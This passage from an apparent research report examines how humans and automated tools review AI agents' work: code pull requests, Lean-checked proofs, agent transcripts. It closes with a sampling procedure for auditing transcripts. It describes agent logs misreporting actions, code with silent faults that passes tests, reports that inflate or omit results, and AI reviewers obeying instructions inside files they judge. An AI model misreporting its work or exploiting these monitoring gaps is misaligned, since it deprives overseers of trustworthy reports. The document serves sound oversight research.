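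The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, though it should have risen if less reading lets more faults through. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out a slower one. These counts leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

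The reviewers treated AI-written code at least as carefully as other code. Pull requests with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as others of the same size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The reviewers were short of time for all code, so the company let more of it through without their review.

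### Proofs that a machine has checked

Mathematics looks like the best case for reviewers, because a computer can check every step of a proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems by an early version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then rewrote each argument in Lean, a formal language whose software rejects any step that does not follow.

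Nobody needs to sample the steps of a proof that Lean has checked, so the prediction that reviewers will see only a small share fails here. But Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the result is new. Scientific American reports that experts spent days reading the nearly 250-page paper closely and concluded that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without properly citing them. OpenAI had first announced that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade. The evidence against this was in other people's papers, so nobody could have found it by reading only OpenAI's manuscript.

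Readers also saw only the successes. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve. Ten solutions out of ten attempts would mean something very different from ten out of a thousand. In February OpenAI had taken on a challenge of ten problems chosen by outside mathematicians, so readers knew how many attempts to expect. Those proofs took longer to judge because, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says, correctness in such specialised fields is hard to establish without expert review.

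In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, only some of which had machine-checked proofs. An expert who needed two days for each would take almost six working years to read them all. If readers behave like the people in the human studies, they will start with the famous problems and judge the rest by those. It would be better for experts to read a random sample of the manuscripts without machine-checked proofs. If they read 30 and found no errors, up to about 10% of the unchecked manuscripts could still be wrong.

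### People who check agents' work

Experiments on people who check AI agents' work are small, but the researchers usually know the right answer and can count what people miss. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks, such as working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, and could watch it, intervene and read a log of its steps. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 produced a wrong result.

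One participant asked for a pizza, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, and believed it, although the browser showed that it had added only two. In another task, the agent had to collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe website. It usually failed because it did not scroll down to a section whose heading was visible. Such omissions are hard to catch from a log, which lists only what the agent did.

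In the second study, people judged finished answers using three types of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary of the task's requirements. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The supervisors in the natural gas study also wanted to see how a junior analyst had worked, and this result suggests a risk in doing so, because a sensible list of steps can reassure a reader even when one of the steps went wrong.

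For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old interface. The study had twelve participants, too few to measure these effects precisely.

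A passing test can have the same effect as a tidy summary. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people use a coding agent to write short functions. The researchers control whether the agent's code is correct, has a fault that the provided tests catch, or has a "silent" fault that passes them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, possibly the same experiment, in which people were confident while missing silent faults. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence that would distinguish correct code from faulty code. The provided tests in *Looks Fine to Me* cannot supply that evidence for silent faults, because both correct code and code with a silent fault pass them.

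Even trained readers disagree about what counts as an error. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators practised together and then marked errors step by step in long transcripts. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.54, where 1 is perfect. The researchers kept only the errors that all three annotators had marked, which is a sensible way to build a clean dataset. But a reviewer looking for a rare and serious fault should follow up anything that even one reader noticed.

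Some researchers stop reading once they see no new kinds of failure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorted failures in agents' code repairs into types, and stopped when two consecutive batches of 50 transcripts produced no new type. A random sample of 100 transcripts has a 37% chance of missing a type that occurs in one transcript in 100. Stopping this way is reasonable for describing common failures, but it would be a poor way to rule out rare ones.

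An AI assistant may help people find more. In a test of *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), an AI system for scientific research, the researchers planted errors in a paper the system had written and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers with the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four, who could also question an AI agent with access to the system's records, found an average of 3.5 each. With four people in each group, differences in skill could account for part of the gap. Only 14 of the 33 problems reported by the group with the AI agent matched a planted error, and the other 19 could have been real faults or false alarms.

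Other tools help people look up facts. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about transcripts, such as which files the agent had produced, faster with a new interface than with a standard dashboard. However, reviewers often don't know what they are looking for, as these participants did.

### Tools that search transcripts

Two widely used tools have a language model read every transcript. Transluce, a research lab, built one of them, Docent, because a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to its *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. As Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes, the user writes a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that do not exist. A model answers it for each transcript separately, and a later step groups the answers by cause.

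Someone who reads only the grouped answers is reading a summary of summaries. Transluce warns that each step can cite only what the user's plan passes directly into it, so a final report may cite earlier answers instead of the transcripts behind them. Intelligence analysts have the same problem with circular reports. Transluce advises users to check the plan, which shows how the software interpreted their question.

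The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with Meridian Labs on the other tool, Inspect Scout. Its users write scanners, small programs that look for one thing in each transcript by matching text or asking a model. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, users can test a scanner on examples that people have labelled. This step matters most, because a scanner may find nothing only because it doesn't work.

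Studies have found that automatic readers can miss a lot. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) audited programs that label agents' behaviour. A type of behaviour that the labelling rule could not represent made up between 10% and 85% of the fault events that the auditors could classify. Another program looked for a line containing the final answer. One model omitted that line in 25 of 840 chemistry transcripts, but 17 of those 25 gave the correct value elsewhere.

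*DiscoveryAgent* tested how well a model could find false claims. The test took 50 claims from the final report of each of three research systems and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. With access to DiscoveryAgent's own records, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 out of 1 on a measure that combines recall and precision. With only the report, it scored 0.268. An official who hears only an analyst's briefing is in a similar position.

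The same model did worse on the other two systems' records, where the evidence was harder to find. One report omitted a warning that the system had used the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three AI auditors that checked the report missed this omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. In another case, auditors caught inflated figures in only seven of nine attempts because the summaries mixed results from different versions of a model. This resembles the rocket analysts' trouble with outdated claims. The test was still easier than real work because the researchers planted errors that the records contradicted. An agent that misunderstood its data from the start would make the same mistake in both its records and its report.

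AI readers can also look for the wrong things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Three AI reviewers found only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised and the researchers had confirmed. In several cases the AI reviewer followed the instructions in the file it was supposed to be judging. Instruction files are an extreme case, but the same could happen with transcripts, which also contain instructions.

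### Which predictions held

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers open a small share | METR's researchers read selected passages, and reviewers at the software company commented on 21% of pull requests | Confirmed, except where software checks every step of a proof |
| They choose by flags, titles or summaries | A keyword search chose METR's first transcripts, and AI agents chose most of the passages | Confirmed for transcripts, untested for code and proofs |
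| They stop when items look alike | One study of code repairs used this as its rule | Untested, since the study did not measure what the rule missed |
| They mistake a clean sample for a clean whole | People overseeing agents were confident while missing faults, but METR's researchers tested their sample and reported that it was incomplete | Partly confirmed |
| They miss statements that other records overturn | One person believed a log that the browser contradicted, and AI auditors confused results from different versions | Partly confirmed, from a few cases |
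| More faults get through as volume grows | Developers at the software company did not undo more changes | Not confirmed, though the measure misses hidden faults |

METR's researchers are the main exception to the pattern. They were deliberately checking for gaps, knew they would publish their methods, and had a second record to compare with the first. A reviewer who must approve 40 pull requests before the weekend has none of these advantages.

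### A review procedure

The evidence suggests that reviewers should combine several methods, because each one misses different faults. A reviewer with 5,000 transcripts could proceed as follows:

1. Number every transcript, and note any that are missing, cut short or altered. If there is a second record of the same work, such as messages or files, trace a random sample of it back to the transcripts.
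2. Read a random sample in full before running any search, to learn what kinds of fault occur. If the transcripts are too long, draw random passages and read what surrounds them.
3. Search the whole collection for each serious fault, including kinds that the sample did not contain. Test each scanner first on known examples, and plant some if there are none. Read what it flags.
4. Give a second reader some of the same transcripts without the first reader's notes. Follow up any fault that either of them found, and use a person, or at least a different model from the one that did the work.
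5. Before relying on an important claim, look for later entries that change it, and check it against the files or test results themselves.
6. Write down what nobody read.

Suppose that five of the 5,000 transcripts contain a serious fault, and that a scanner catches 80% of such faults and wrongly flags 2% of the other transcripts. It would flag about 104 transcripts, four of them faulty. An analyst who read 30 of the flagged transcripts at random would have a 75% chance of finding at least one faulty one, compared with 3% for 30 drawn at random from the whole collection.

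The scanner would find nothing, however, if the five transcripts contained a fault that nobody had thought to look for. A random sample can reveal such a fault if it is common. A sample of 100 transcripts would include at least one with the fault more than 99% of the time if 5% of all the transcripts had it. Both methods would probably miss a rare fault that nobody expects, and analysts should note this in the written record.

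At 40 minutes per transcript, reading 100 random transcripts and the 104 flagged ones would take 136 hours. A second reader would need another 33 hours to read 50 of them. The total of about 169 hours is roughly four weeks of work for one person, compared with 3,333 hours to read everything. A reviewer with only one week could read 30 random transcripts and 30 flagged ones, and say that the result is weaker.

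The record of the full review might look like this:

| Part of the collection | Transcripts | What readers did | What could remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 100 | Read in full, found no serious faults | Faults in up to about 3% of the whole collection |
| Flagged by the scanner | 104 | Read in full, found four serious faults | Faults that the reader did not recognise |
| Second reading, drawn from the two groups above | 50 | Another person read them separately, found no further faults | Faults that both readers missed |
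| Everything else | About 4,800 | Nobody read them; a scanner searched them for one fault and caught 80% of test cases | About one more fault of that kind, and any number of rare faults of other kinds |
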